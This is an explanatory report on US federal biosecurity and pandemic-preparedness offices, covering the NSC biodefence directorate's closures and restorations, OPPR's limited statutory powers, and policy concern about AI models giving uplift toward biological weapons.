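# US Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness Offices and Their Role in AI Policy

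## What are the US biosecurity offices, and why does AI concern them?

The US biosecurity offices are the parts of the federal government that guard against dangerous germs and toxins, whether the threat comes from nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. A few small offices are in the White House, where they advise the president and try to coordinate the rest of the government. The larger ones belong to the departments of health, defence, homeland security, state, energy, agriculture and commerce, to the FBI and to the intelligence agencies. These have the laboratories, most of the staff and most of the legal powers. Since 2023, many officials in these offices have also worked on AI policy because of the concern that AI models could help people make biological weapons.

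### Biosecurity, biodefence and global health security

People in the field use the following three terms loosely, so this report defines them. *Biosecurity* means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents and of the means to make them, for example by locking laboratory freezers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, distinguishes it from biosafety, which protects laboratory workers and their neighbours from accidents through measures such as gloves and filtered air. *Biodefence* means detecting, deterring, responding to and recovering from biological threats. *Global health security* is work across borders to prevent, detect and contain outbreaks before they spread.

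The official meaning of biodefence is wider still. In the White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022), it includes prevention and covers incidents "whether naturally occurring, accidental, or deliberate" in people, animals, plants or the environment. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the health department's emergency-preparedness arm, lists biosecurity as one branch of biodefence, alongside arms control, disease surveillance and vaccine development. In everyday Washington speech, though, "biosecurity" often means all of biodefence. Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, uses the word for a job he held under President Biden, and the crisis he describes is a case of bird flu in a village.

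A hypothetical outbreak shows what each office does. Suppose forty people in a mid-sized American city develop severe pneumonia in one week, and hospital laboratories cannot identify the cause.

| Official | First question | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemiologist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | What is it, and does it pass from person to person? | Biodefence |
| Agriculture Department veterinarian | Are animals sick too? | Biodefence |
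| Preparedness official at the health department | Is there a drug or a vaccine, and do the hospitals have enough beds? | Biodefence |
| Laboratory inspector | Does any laboratory nearby hold this organism, and is a sample missing? | Biosecurity |
| FBI agent | Did somebody do this, and where did they get the material? | Biosecurity |
| Intelligence analyst | Does a foreign weapons programme work with anything like it? | Biosecurity and biodefence |
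| State Department health diplomat | Have other countries seen cases, and will they share samples? | Global health security |
| White House senior director for biodefence | Who is missing from this conversation, and does the president need to know tonight? | All three |

The answers depend on one another. If the FBI agent finds that someone released the germ, the epidemiologist has to look for a second release as well as for contagion, and the diplomat has to send a very different message. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) devote a chapter of their Harvard report, *Deterrence by Resilience*, to the difficulty of telling natural, accidental and deliberate events apart. They expect this problem to matter more as AI-aided biological design spreads.

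### How a question reaches the president

The senior director in the last row works in the Executive Office of the President, the staffs that serve the president directly. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker from a health-policy research group, lists several of the office's units, including the Office of Management and Budget, which handles the budget; the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which writes many federal rules on research and has a large role in AI policy; the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR); and the National Security Council (NSC).

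Strictly, the NSC is the president's forum for security policy, which Congress created in 1947, but people more often use the name to mean the staff who prepare its meetings. The staff works in directorates, each covering a region or subject and usually led by a senior director. The directorate for biological threats was called Global Health Security and Biodefense under Presidents Obama and Biden, and Biosecurity and Pandemic Response in 2025.

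Most of the people in these directorates are on detail, meaning a temporary loan from another part of the government. NPR (2025) described the NSC staff as mainly policy experts detailed from the State Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies. Slattery, Pamuk and Landay (2026) reported in *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* that when the senior director for Europe was about to leave in June 2026, a White House official explained that his detail from the National Defense University was expiring.

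A senior director, who has no laboratory or vaccine stockpile, mostly chairs meetings, presses departments for answers and judges what deserves the attention of people higher up. Panjabi gives an example from 2023. Staff in the Situation Room, the White House's watch centre, told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote part of Cambodia, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief Biden at once. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained human-to-human transmission would be the signal to act. They worked with health officials to compare data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and decided not to disturb the president.

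Questions that require a decision by several departments go through a slower process, called the *interagency process*. In the invented outbreak, one such question might be whether to buy vaccine before anyone knows how far the disease will spread. President Trump set out this process on his first day back in office, in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025).

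The question starts in a policy coordination committee, which consists of officials at roughly the assistant secretary level and is chaired by a member of the NSC staff. They work out the options: buy now, buy a little, or wait for more data. Before 2025, these committees were called interagency policy committees. Senior directors generally chaired them, and they did much of the daily policy work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' teaching case *Dispute in the East China Sea in 2016 (NSC)*. If the committee cannot agree, the question goes to the Deputies Committee, made up of each department's second-in-command. The deputies also check whether the analysis is good enough for their bosses. Above them is the Principals Committee, made up of Cabinet members and chaired by the national security adviser. The principals can settle a matter themselves only by consensus, meaning every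 voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains. One formal objection sends the matter to the full NSC, which the president chairs.

According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the many steps are meant to let officials work through disagreements at lower levels, so that the president chooses among the best options and every department with a stake is heard.

Trump's list of NSC members includes the secretaries of state, the treasury, defence, energy and the interior. It omits the Secretary of Health and Human Services and the Secretary of Commerce, whose department tests AI models. The national security adviser may invite anyone, and would presumably invite the health secretary in a serious outbreak. But the only member who works solely on biological threats is the director of OPPR, who has a seat because Congress required it by law.

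Presidents can bypass this formal process and decide with two or three people, in which case a committee's options have little influence. Slattery and colleagues reported that the NSC had played a diminished role in Trump's second term, with most of its staff excluded from key decisions and Marco Rubio serving as both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser.

### Offices that presidents create and offices that Congress creates

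Congress created the NSC but left most of its internal organization to the president, and new presidents change it. Trump issued his first memorandum on the NSC's organization eight days into his first term. The Congressional Research Service (2017), Congress's research arm, described this as consistent with earlier administrations' practice. Biden signed his own memorandum on February 4, 2021, and Trump revoked it in the 2025 memorandum.

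A directorate inside this system lasts as long as the president and the national security adviser want it. They can close one without a vote in Congress, and perhaps without an announcement, since a directorate can empty out as its borrowed staff finish their temporary assignments.

OPPR is better protected because Congress established it by statute in December 2022, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* gives it a director, up to 25 employees and its seat on the NSC. However, the director's main function is to advise the president and help coordinate the departments. The president chooses the director, and the statute sets no deadline for doing so. Congress can guarantee that the office exists in law, and it controls the funding, but it has no practical way to make a president listen to the director.

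### Why no agency is in charge

ASPR lists eighteen departments and agencies with a part in the national biodefence strategy, including less obvious ones such as Labor, Transportation and the Treasury. Even a single task can involve many of them. The 2022 White House plan called for systems to share outbreak data and samples with other countries, and it assigned that work to two lead departments, State and Health, with ten more bodies in support.

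Dividing biosecurity among several agencies makes some sense. The Agriculture Department handles a virus in dairy cattle, but if it infects a farmhand, the CDC gets involved too. If someone steals a sample, the FBI investigates. If a hostile state is growing the same virus, that concerns the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. The Heritage Foundation's *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy* quotes GAO's description of these as challenges "no single agency can address alone". A single biosecurity department would have to recruit veterinarians from agriculture and detectives from the police, and the ones it got would probably be less capable.

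According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, no single federal statute governs biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond those in the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold certain listed germs and toxins.

When responsibility is spread across agencies, it is hard to get one of them to give up resources for another. Under the first national strategy, of 2018, the health secretary chaired the committee that was meant to bring the agencies together. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) reports that officials were unsure how they would decide to move resources between agencies to fill a gap, and that auditors found no clear process for making or enforcing such decisions. A department that chairs a committee of its equals has trouble overruling them, which is the practical argument for a coordinator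 in the White House. The White House took over the lead under the 2022 strategy.

### Where AI comes in

*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intersection of AI and biology was "center stage" at a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whereas two years earlier it had been a "boutique issue". AI raises two concerns, which involve different software and different users.

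One concern is general-purpose models, especially *frontier AI models*, the most capable ones at a given time. These can answer questions on almost any subject, including biology, and can keep answering as the work goes on. That matters because laboratory work fails constantly, often for reasons that published papers leave out. When cells die or a culture will not grow, someone with years of laboratory experience can make a good guess at the cause. A model that guesses as well could substitute for that experience. One warning sign Panjabi looks for is evidence that a person without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgment.

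The other concern is *biological AI tools*, models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict what a molecule will do or to design a new one. Many of these are of little use to a beginner, who would not know what to ask for. The worry is that a skilled user could design something that does not exist in nature. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* raises the possibility of entirely new pathogens. A more immediate problem involves *nucleic acid synthesis screening*, in which companies that sell made-to-order DNA and RNA check orders and customers for signs of danger. Much of this screening compares orders with known dangerous sequences. An AI tool might write a sequence that does the same harm but looks unfamiliar, and the Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards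 and Technology (NIST) that current screening could miss it.

The distinction between general models and design tools is not firm, because a general model can run a design tool for a user who could not run it alone. For reasons like this, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to treat AI models, design tools and automated laboratories as one connected system.

The usual measure of the danger is *uplift*, or how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI model than with the other resources available. In a hypothetical trial, three of twenty novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure using textbooks and a search engine, and five of another twenty complete it with a model's help. The uplift is the difference, two in twenty. A model can produce alarming facts and give no uplift if those facts are in any library. Uplift can also differ from one step to the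 next. Panjabi points out that a model may write a protocol for making a pathogen, but the person who has it still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory.

This work is hard to regulate because biology is *dual use*, which officially means intended for legitimate purposes but open to both good and bad applications. To learn which bird flu strains to fear, scientists have to study how the virus adapts to mammals, as would someone who wanted to make it worse. Panjabi mentions a researcher who used the AI company Anthropic's models to work on that question. It was one of five cases of biological misuse that the company disclosed, and it banned the accounts. The Congressional Research Service adds that the people in Anthropic's September 2026 report were "working scientists" and that the company did not assert that they intended harm.

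The biosecurity offices also want to use AI in their own work. Participants at the Livermore workshop expected it to help detect attacks, trace who was behind them and produce treatments quickly. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants generally saw emerging technologies as a net gain for US defence against biological threats. Officials who ask for tighter limits on what models may do with biology could therefore slow vaccine development.

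Like the forty pneumonia cases, a question such as "how much uplift does this new model give?" involves several parts of the government. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, can test the model. The people who know what makes a pathogen dangerous are mostly in the health and defence departments and the national laboratories. The intelligence agencies hold the information about who might want a biological weapon, and much of it is secret. White House staff are ordinarily responsible for bringing these groups together and getting them to agree on the question.

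## Why has the White House biodefence office been closed and reopened?

Presidents have tended to set up a White House biodefence office after a biological scare, and their successors have tended to close it once the scare faded. Kenneth Bernard, a doctor who ran the office under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, blames the incoming foreign policy chiefs at the National Security Council (NSC). In the March 2020 PBS NewsHour interview *Why U.S. national security community has never prioritized public health until now*, he says each new chief quickly decided that the office dealt with "a health issue" and that its work belonged in the health department. He argues that nobody would have closed the NSC's Russia office because they weren't interested in Russia.

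His explanation fits the 2001 closure well and the 2009 closure partly, but it fits the 2018 closure less well. The 2018 closure, which people still argue about, came more than a year into a presidency, and the official reason was that the NSC staff had too many overlapping offices.

| Date | Change | Who decided | Trigger | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Bernard joins the NSC staff as health adviser | Clinton White House | Spread of HIV | Disease is a security problem |
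| Early 2001 | Post abolished | Incoming Bush team | New president | Health belongs to the health department (Bernard's account) |
| 2002 | Biodefence staff on the Homeland Security Council | Bush | Anthrax letters | Preventing and surviving biological attack |
| 2009 | Duties split between two NSC teams | Obama | Merger of the homeland and national security staffs | One staff for threats at home and abroad |
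| 2016 | Directorate for global health security and biodefence | Obama | Ebola in West Africa | Outbreaks abroad need standing White House attention |
| May 2018 | Directorate merged into another | John Bolton, national security adviser | NSC reorganization | Streamlining |
| January 2021 | Directorate restored | Biden | COVID-19 | One office for domestic and global biological threats |

### The first health adviser and the anthrax letters

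The office began with one person, Bernard, who was senior adviser for security and health on Clinton's NSC staff. He served from August 1998 to January 2001, according to a biography from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Government Executive's *Ebola Returns Just as the White House Loses Its Top Biodefense Expert* (2018) credits the Clinton administration with being the first to formally recognize disease preparedness as a matter of national security.

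Bush's team abolished the post when it took office. That autumn somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, and five people died. Bernard went first to the health department, where he created the job of security and intelligence adviser to the secretary. In November 2002 he returned to the White House as senior director for biodefence on the Homeland Security Council, which Bush had set up as a counterpart to the NSC for domestic threats. His office had five people.

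Bernard's job was mostly persuasion. Government Executive's *Kenneth W. Bernard* (2004) reports that he drew less on medicine than on his knowledge of how departments bargain with one another. He wanted the officials who would carry out a policy to feel that it was theirs. In April 2004 Bush signed a national biodefence policy, and the staff grew over his two terms. A later member, Richard Hatchett, was director for biodefence policy in 2005 and 2006. According to *Science and Technology*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, Hatchett was a principal author of the plan for carrying out the national pandemic influenza strategy.

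In 2009 Obama merged the staffs of the Homeland Security Council and the NSC, which left biodefence split between the resilience team and the team for weapons of mass destruction. Bernard says the new administration saw no big epidemic coming and "abolished the office again". That account must be incomplete, because a new strain of H1N1 influenza caused a pandemic within months of Obama's inauguration, and in November 2009 Obama signed a directive on biological threats. The work continued, but apparently no senior official did it full time. The 2009 change that Bernard calls an abolition looks very much like the later one that Trump's defenders called a merger.

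### Ebola and the directorate that followed

Five years later the largest Ebola epidemic on record broke out in West Africa, with over 27,000 cases and 11,000 deaths. *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, a 2018 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the Obama administration "sluggish". Officials took months to recognize how badly the World Health Organization and its partners were failing. In mid-September 2014 Obama announced that up to 3,000 troops would go to Liberia. Then a traveller, Thomas Eric Duncan, infected two nurses in Dallas, and fear spread much faster than the disease. In October Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer and veteran White House aide whom the press called the Ebola czar, to coordinate the response.

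Vanity Fair's *How Trump Gutted Obama's Pandemic-Preparedness Systems* (2020) describes the Obama White House more favourably, as having clear protocols and chains of command. Beth Cameron, a civil servant who later ran the directorate, and her colleagues quickly wrote a memo to Susan Rice, the national security adviser. Both accounts may be right, because a staff can know what to do and still lack anyone with the rank to make a dozen agencies do it. Klain's appointment suggests that the White House lacked such a person.

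In February 2015 the NSC began a study of what had gone well and badly. Christopher Kirchhoff, who led it, writes in Al Majalla that 26 departments and agencies took part, and that the 73-page result contained 21 findings and recommendations. A new directorate for global health security and biodefence followed, with Cameron as a senior director.

Published accounts give different start dates for the directorate. Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved*, an entry in a Columbia University tracker, dates it to 2014, while CSIS dates it to the fall of 2016. A president can create a directorate without publishing anything, so there may be no founding document. The closest is the White House's *Executive Order 13747*, which Obama signed on November 4, 2016, but it doesn't mention a directorate. In it, he told the NSC staff to convene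 a council of agencies for the Global Health Security Agenda, an international programme launched in 2014 to help countries detect and contain outbreaks. The national security adviser was to choose a member of the NSC staff to chair the council.

2016 is still the better date for the office's creation. Under the order, the NSC staff took on this standing job in November of that year, which agrees with CSIS. It also fits the account in Government Executive, where the split duties came back together "over time". The epidemic peaked and the Agenda began in 2014, and writers have probably confused that year with the year the office was created. Cheddar's *Former White House Pandemic Official Calls for Unified Response to Reopening*, for example, states that the Obama administration established the office "after the Ebola outbreak in 2014", where 2014 could be the date of the outbreak or of the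 office. Some people, including Cameron, were certainly doing the work in the White House before 2016.

The 2016 order was also narrower than its later reputation suggests. The council had to meet at least four times a year and could give guidance only by consensus. Its job was mostly to help other countries reach their targets. A clause at the end left the coordination of emergency response unchanged, so the order did not put anyone in the White House in charge of the next epidemic.

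National Security Council (NSC) staff left a 69-page guide to the early decisions in an outbreak, the *Pandemic Playbook* (2016). It covers what to ask, which agency would know, and which choices need senior officials. The playbook makes the NSC's committees the main forum for those choices, under Obama's procedures or whatever replaced them. It also lists new coronaviruses among the pathogens to worry about.

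In May 2020 Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, said that the Obama administration had left no "game plan" for a pandemic. Klain posted a link to the playbook, and McConnell admitted the mistake within days. KFF Health News' *Evidence Shows Obama Team Left A Pandemic 'Game Plan' For Trump Administration* recounts the episode and describes the exercises and briefings that outgoing officials held for their successors. Trump's press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, held up the playbook for reporters, called it "insufficient" and said that the administration had done its own work in 2018. Axios' *Road not taken* (2020) repeats Politico's reports that an NSC official had earlier called the playbook "quite dated" and that Trump's team was briefed on it in 2017 but never fully adopted it.

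The new administration knew of the plan, which was a list of questions for committees to work through. Its usefulness depended on someone in the White House convening the committees early and making them answer.

### What happened in May 2018

Trump kept the directorate at first. Tim Ziemer, a retired rear admiral who had coordinated the President's Malaria Initiative, was its senior director from 2017. Public health experts of both parties admired him. He oversaw the national biodefence strategy that Congress had demanded in 2016, and reported to H.R. McMaster, the national security adviser, and Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser. Bossert, who had taken a personal interest in biodefence, had announced the strategy at a conference in Aspen. He said there that the country had never had a comprehensive one, according to Defense Daily's *White House Initiates Comprehensive Biodefense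 Strategy, Official Says*.

John Bolton replaced McMaster in the spring of 2018, and Bossert left in April. Government Executive reports that Bossert resigned, while Snopes' *Did Trump Fire the US Pandemic Response Team?* reports that the administration fired him. Ziemer left on May 8, the day the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed a new Ebola outbreak. That same week, Trump asked Congress to take back $252 million set aside for Ebola. Williams' *Head of Global Health Security Ousted from White House* quotes an NSC spokesperson as saying that Ziemer left "on the warmest of terms", but the Sabin Center's entry repeats a report that he was "pushed out".

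Bolton's reorganization ended both Ziemer's post and his directorate. Spokesman Robert Palladino said the aim was to "streamline" the NSC and combine offices with similar missions. CSIS inferred that Bolton was also consolidating power and settling scores with Bossert, and that the White House was slighting Obama's legacy, but it cited no document or witness for these motives. It is unclear how closely Trump was involved. When a reporter asked him about the closure in March 2020, he said he didn't know about it.

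Most of the staff stayed. Andrea Hall, the senior director for weapons of mass destruction and biodefence, took over Ziemer's duties and his remaining team, which included Luciana Borio, an infectious-disease doctor who had led epidemic responses at the Food and Drug Administration. Hall had spent 13 years working on nuclear proliferation and related weapons before joining the NSC in 2016. According to the Sabin Center, some people moved to a unit for international organizations. CSIS thought the decision was a serious error but noted that Ziemer's "talented team members" were still in the White House.

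The strategy that Ziemer had been working on came out four months later, on September 18, 2018. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on the National Biodefense Strategy* (2018), officials explained the delay by saying that Congress had asked for a plan covering four departments, but the administration had found fifteen with a role in biodefence, plus the intelligence agencies. When a reporter from *Science* asked what was changing, an official answered that nobody had been clearly accountable until then.

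Trump's remedy was to make the health secretary the federal lead for carrying out the strategy, under a directive he signed that day, *Support for National Biodefense* (NSPM-14). The secretary chaired a new steering committee with seven other members, including the secretaries of state, defence, agriculture and homeland security. A coordination team inside the health department did the daily work. Each year the departments were to report their biodefence activities and spending. The team would check those reports for gaps and duplication, and the departments would use the results in their next budget requests. The national security adviser kept the lead on policy, and disputes that the committee couldn't settle went up through the NSC.

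The strategy covered natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks, so the closure did not narrow official policy to bioweapons, as some critics had feared it would. But Trump moved coordination of the work from White House staff to a department in the same year that the White House lost its only senior official responsible for the subject.

### Merged or dissolved?

The closure became a national argument almost two years later, as COVID-19 spread. On March 16, 2020, Tim Morrison, who had joined the NSC staff in 2018 and run the merged directorate for a year, defended the reorganisation in the *Washington Post*. In *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office*, Morrison (2020) says that Bolton combined three directorates, which covered arms control and nonproliferation, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health and biodefence. Their work overlaps,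 since someone tracking a state's weapons programme and someone tracking outbreaks may both need to know about the same germ. Morrison thought the combined unit was stronger because its experts could pool what they knew.

Morrison also says the biodefence staff drafted the 2018 strategy and its directive, worked on an order to modernize influenza vaccines, and coordinated the US response to the Ebola outbreak in Congo that ended in 2020. The NSC had quadrupled since the Clinton years to nearly 400 people, and Robert Gates, defence secretary under Bush and Obama, was among those who thought it too large. Morrison says that later cuts spared the biodefence staff.

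The critics had made their case in 2018, before the COVID-19 pandemic. Klain thought well of Hall but expected that epidemics would "always take a back seat" in an office that also handled nuclear and chemical weapons. He also predicted that the team would focus more on deliberate attacks than on natural outbreaks, which are more frequent. Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called Hall "amazing" but said Hall now had to divide time between epidemics and other concerns, including North Korea and Iran.

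Cameron objected that it was now unclear who in the White House would be in charge of a pandemic response. CSIS was most concerned about access, because the directorate had given health security more influence among the president's security advisers and a way to reach the most senior officials. A lower-ranking specialist may know just as much but is less likely to get through to the national security adviser.

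The two sides disagree less about events than the words "dissolved" and "merged" suggest. The experts stayed and their work continued, as Morrison says, but the critics are right that a senior post devoted to biological threats disappeared. Morrison's list of achievements shows that the merged office could draft policy and manage an outbreak abroad, but it doesn't address Klain's question of what would happen when an epidemic and a weapons crisis needed the same person's attention at once. Both sides also had something to defend, since Morrison ran the office after the merger, Cameron ran it before, and Klain had held the emergency job that the directorate was supposed to make unnecessary.

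### What the COVID-19 response can and can't settle

The fullest official review of the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic is *Historically Unprepared* (2022), which the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee wrote after almost two years of interviews and document requests. Its judgments on Trump warrant some caution because one party's staff wrote it, but it also criticizes earlier administrations and blames years of low funding, weak disease surveillance and dependence on foreign suppliers.

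Some of its evidence supports Morrison, because it shows that Bolton's merger didn't stop a warning from reaching the president, whatever other effects it had on the NSC. The NSC was coordinating the response by January 14, 2020, a week before the first confirmed American case. In late January the deputy national security adviser, Matthew Pottinger, heard from Chinese scientists that the virus was spreading out of control and that about half of the cases showed no symptoms. The warning was "don't think 2003, think 1918", meaning a great pandemic rather than a contained outbreak like SARS. It went to Trump immediately.

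Many of the worst failures were also well beyond the control of a small White House staff. The CDC's test kits didn't work, and the agency took weeks to find out why. By February 29 it had tested fewer than 1,200 people, though tens of thousands had probably caught the virus. The health department's two emergency funds were nearly empty in January, and one of them had received no new money since 1999. The national stockpile held a small fraction of the masks and gowns that hospitals would need. A good senior director would have kept raising these problems, but several administrations had already left such problems alone.

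Other evidence helps the critics. The lead passed from the NSC to the health secretary on January 29, to Vice President Pence on February 26 and to FEMA, the disaster agency, on March 19. That is four leads in a little over nine weeks, and it bears out Cameron's worry about who would be in charge. (Federal plans did already name the health department as the lead in a public health emergency, so the second of the four was at least expected.)

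On February 7, a State Department memo reported that a large manufacturer could make only a tenth of its usual output of hazmat and surgical gowns because it lacked fabric from Wuhan. The next day, a Homeland Security report noted that 96 percent of pharmacy owners and managers were short of surgical masks. But in mid-February, the health department concluded that there were "no known immediate problems with medical supply chains". Early that month, the State Department had shipped 17.8 tons of donated protective equipment to China.

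Three departments each had part of the relevant information, and one drew the opposite conclusion from the other two. A White House coordinator is supposed to catch that kind of contradiction, but this one persisted even though there was a White House task force at the time and, by Morrison's account, a full biodefence staff. A dedicated senior director might have spotted it, but the review can't establish that.

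We also can't know what a senior director for biodefence would have achieved with Trump. The administration's first broad attempt to slow the virus nationwide came on March 16, 55 days after the first confirmed case and the same day Morrison wrote that NSC staffing was "fully up to the job". Trump had heard the virus compared to the 1918 flu about six weeks earlier. A senior director might have repeated that comparison every morning, presented a plan and got a decision in February, or might have lost the argument to advisers who feared for the economy.

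The closure probably made coordination somewhat worse, but it seems to explain only a small part of what went wrong. Cameron went further than the evidence allows when she told Cheddar that she "definitely" thought the country would have been better prepared with a practised senior team that worked on nothing else. The earlier cases support this view but don't prove it. In 2014, when biodefence was split between two teams, Obama had to find a czar in the middle of the epidemic. The merged office later coped with Ebola in Congo, but the agencies knew that disease well and the outbreak didn't test American hospitals.

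### Restoration, and a different answer to who is in charge

Calls to bring the post back began before COVID-19. A bipartisan group of lawmakers and experts recommended it in November 2019, and 27 senators wrote to the national security adviser about it on February 18, 2020. On January 20, 2021, his first day in office, Biden signed an order stating that "there shall be an NSC Directorate on Global Health Security and Biodefense" (Jacobson 2021, *Biden restores White House office for global health security*). Its senior director would oversee the council that Obama created in 2016.

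Obama's order did not mention the directorate, so Bolton could close it without a presidential order being revoked. Biden's order formally required the office, but a later president could revoke that requirement.

Cameron came back to lead the directorate. Raj Panjabi, who like Ziemer had run the President's Malaria Initiative, followed her in early 2022. The immediate work by then was getting donated COVID-19 vaccines administered in poorer countries, but he also wanted faster responses to future outbreaks. Panjabi told Igoe (2022), in the interview *'The vision is to transform global health security'*, that success would mean health workers detecting an outbreak within seven days, reporting it within one more, and having control measures in place within another seven. Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force major general, took over in 2023.

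During Panjabi's tenure the administration rewrote the strategy, and on October 18, 2022, Biden signed a memorandum, NSM-15, to replace Trump's directive. Both the memorandum and the directive have the national security adviser lead on policy, require every department to fit its biodefence spending to the strategy, and exempt intelligence work and criminal investigations from information sharing.

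The Trump and Biden administrations differed on who should make departments follow through on biodefence plans. Trump had given that job to the health secretary. The White House's *Countering Biological Threats, Enhancing Pandemic Preparedness, and Achieving Global Health Security* (2022) gave it to the national security adviser, with the biodefence directorate handling it day to day. At least once a quarter, the directorate had to meet with the lead agencies at assistant secretary level to review what was late and why. It then had to report to the national security adviser with options for fixing the problems, and the adviser had to send the president a summary once a year. Departments also had to review their biodefence budgets with NSC staff every year, and Cabinet-level officials had to rehearse a health emergency.

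There is a case for coordinating biodefence from either the health department or the White House. A health secretary has a large department, a budget, laboratories and a duty to answer to Congress. The coordination team that Trump put in the health department could have built up records and habits that outlast one president's staff. But the secretary was chairing a committee of equals, a weakness that GAO's auditors had found in 2020. White House staff can bring the other departments together more easily because they speak for the president, but they therefore lose most of their influence if the president or the national security adviser stops listening to them. The White House directorate could also report that a department was behind, but it could not redirect that department's money.

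Biden probably decided to reopen the directorate because of COVID-19. After a year in which the lead passed from one body to another, few people in his administration would have argued against giving the White House a direct role. The memorandum also gave the directorate recurring duties that other officials would notice if they stopped, which makes it somewhat harder to close the directorate quietly.

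Two months later Congress created OPPR, the pandemic office, by statute, and in August 2023 Friedrichs left the directorate to become its first director. When Biden's term ended in January 2025, the White House had two offices for biological threats.

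## Who is responsible for what, and by what authority?

Congress set OPPR's duties in law. Its director can advise the president, bring officials together and report to Congress, but has almost no authority to give orders. The departments hold nearly all the money and the powers to quarantine a herd, buy a vaccine or arrest a suspect.

### What Congress gave OPPR and what it held back

The president appoints the OPPR director without a Senate vote, whereas the next section of the U.S. Code requires one for the head of ASPR in the health department. This makes the OPPR post quick to fill, but senators have no confirmation hearing at which to question the nominee. The director is paid at level II of the federal executive scale, the same level as a deputy secretary in a large department. Cabinet secretaries are at level I, so the director often has to ask people of higher rank to cooperate.

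Under the statute, the director is the president's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness and response. The director also coordinates federal work on "pandemic and other biological threats", which covers deliberate attacks and, presumably, a pathogen designed with AI. Congress passed the law a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the law mentions emerging technologies three times, each time as something helpful.

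The director does much of the coordinating through committees. The director leads a working group with members from the health, homeland security and defence departments and the budget office, and co-chairs the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) with the health secretary. PHEMCE is a committee that plans which vaccines, drugs and tests the government should develop and buy. The director also oversees emergency exercises and is supposed to make sure that agencies act on the problems they reveal. Once the government starts responding to a dangerous outbreak, the director has ten days to appoint someone to deal with industry.

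Congress also asked for three documents. A review of existing plans was due by December 29, 2023, less than five months after Friedrichs took office. A report on threats, agencies' roles and obstacles was due to the president and two congressional committees six months later, and every two years after that. The office also had to publish a five-year outlook within its first year of operation. These deadlines help Congress notice if a president neglects the office, though the statute sets no penalty for missing them.

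The director's duties include "providing strategic direction to the heads" of departments, but nothing in the statute obliges a secretary to follow that direction. The director also has to act within the National Response Framework, the government's general plan for emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service report *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (Sekar, 2023), the framework makes the health department the primary agency for the public health and medical side of an emergency.

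The director can't compel agencies to hand over information either. Under the statute, agencies are "authorized" but not required to provide it. The director can borrow an agency's staff only if its head agrees, and the working group can only make recommendations.

Congress gave the director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, another White House office, the power to review other agencies' drug-control budgets and formally declare them inadequate. The OPPR director has no such power over biodefence budgets. A cabinet secretary who disagrees with the OPPR director therefore has little to fear unless the president is likely to side with the director.

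### Starting without a budget

Congress creates an office and funds it in separate steps. Sekar notes that the 2022 law authorized new programmes but appropriated no money for them. The government then ran on a series of stopgap spending laws, which mostly continue the previous year's funding, and OPPR had none to continue. In January 2024, Amanda Jezek of the Infectious Diseases Society of America pointed to the missing budget bills and told Healio (*Is the US prepared for the next pandemic*, 2024) that "we're not quite where we need to be yet".

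After leaving office, Friedrichs told CNN that his team had estimated that doing everything in the statute would cost about $6.8 million. He said Congress never appropriated that sum, though it eventually added money to the budget of the Executive Office of the President without reserving any of it for OPPR (Goodman, *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*).

The office relied on borrowed staff whose home agencies agreed to keep paying them. Goodman puts the staff at about 20, and Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*, an article by one of the office's former leaders, puts it at more than 20. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) reports 15 employees in 2024. The counts may differ because they come from different months or treat borrowed staff differently.

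An official on loan from the CDC knows whom to call there and costs the White House nothing. But borrowing staff also makes the coordinating office dependent on the agencies it coordinates. An agency that is short of people, or annoyed with the White House, can decline to send anyone. And a borrowed official who expects to return to the CDC in a year might hesitate to tell the president that the CDC is the problem.

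### How OPPR and the NSC directorate divided the work

The White House launched the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in the summer of 2023 to coordinate the domestic response to outbreaks. OPPR took over the work of the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams. Biden completed the transfer in April 2024 with Executive Order 14122, which abolished the post of COVID-19 coordinator and gave its remaining duties to the OPPR director. The order did not change the departments' legal authority.

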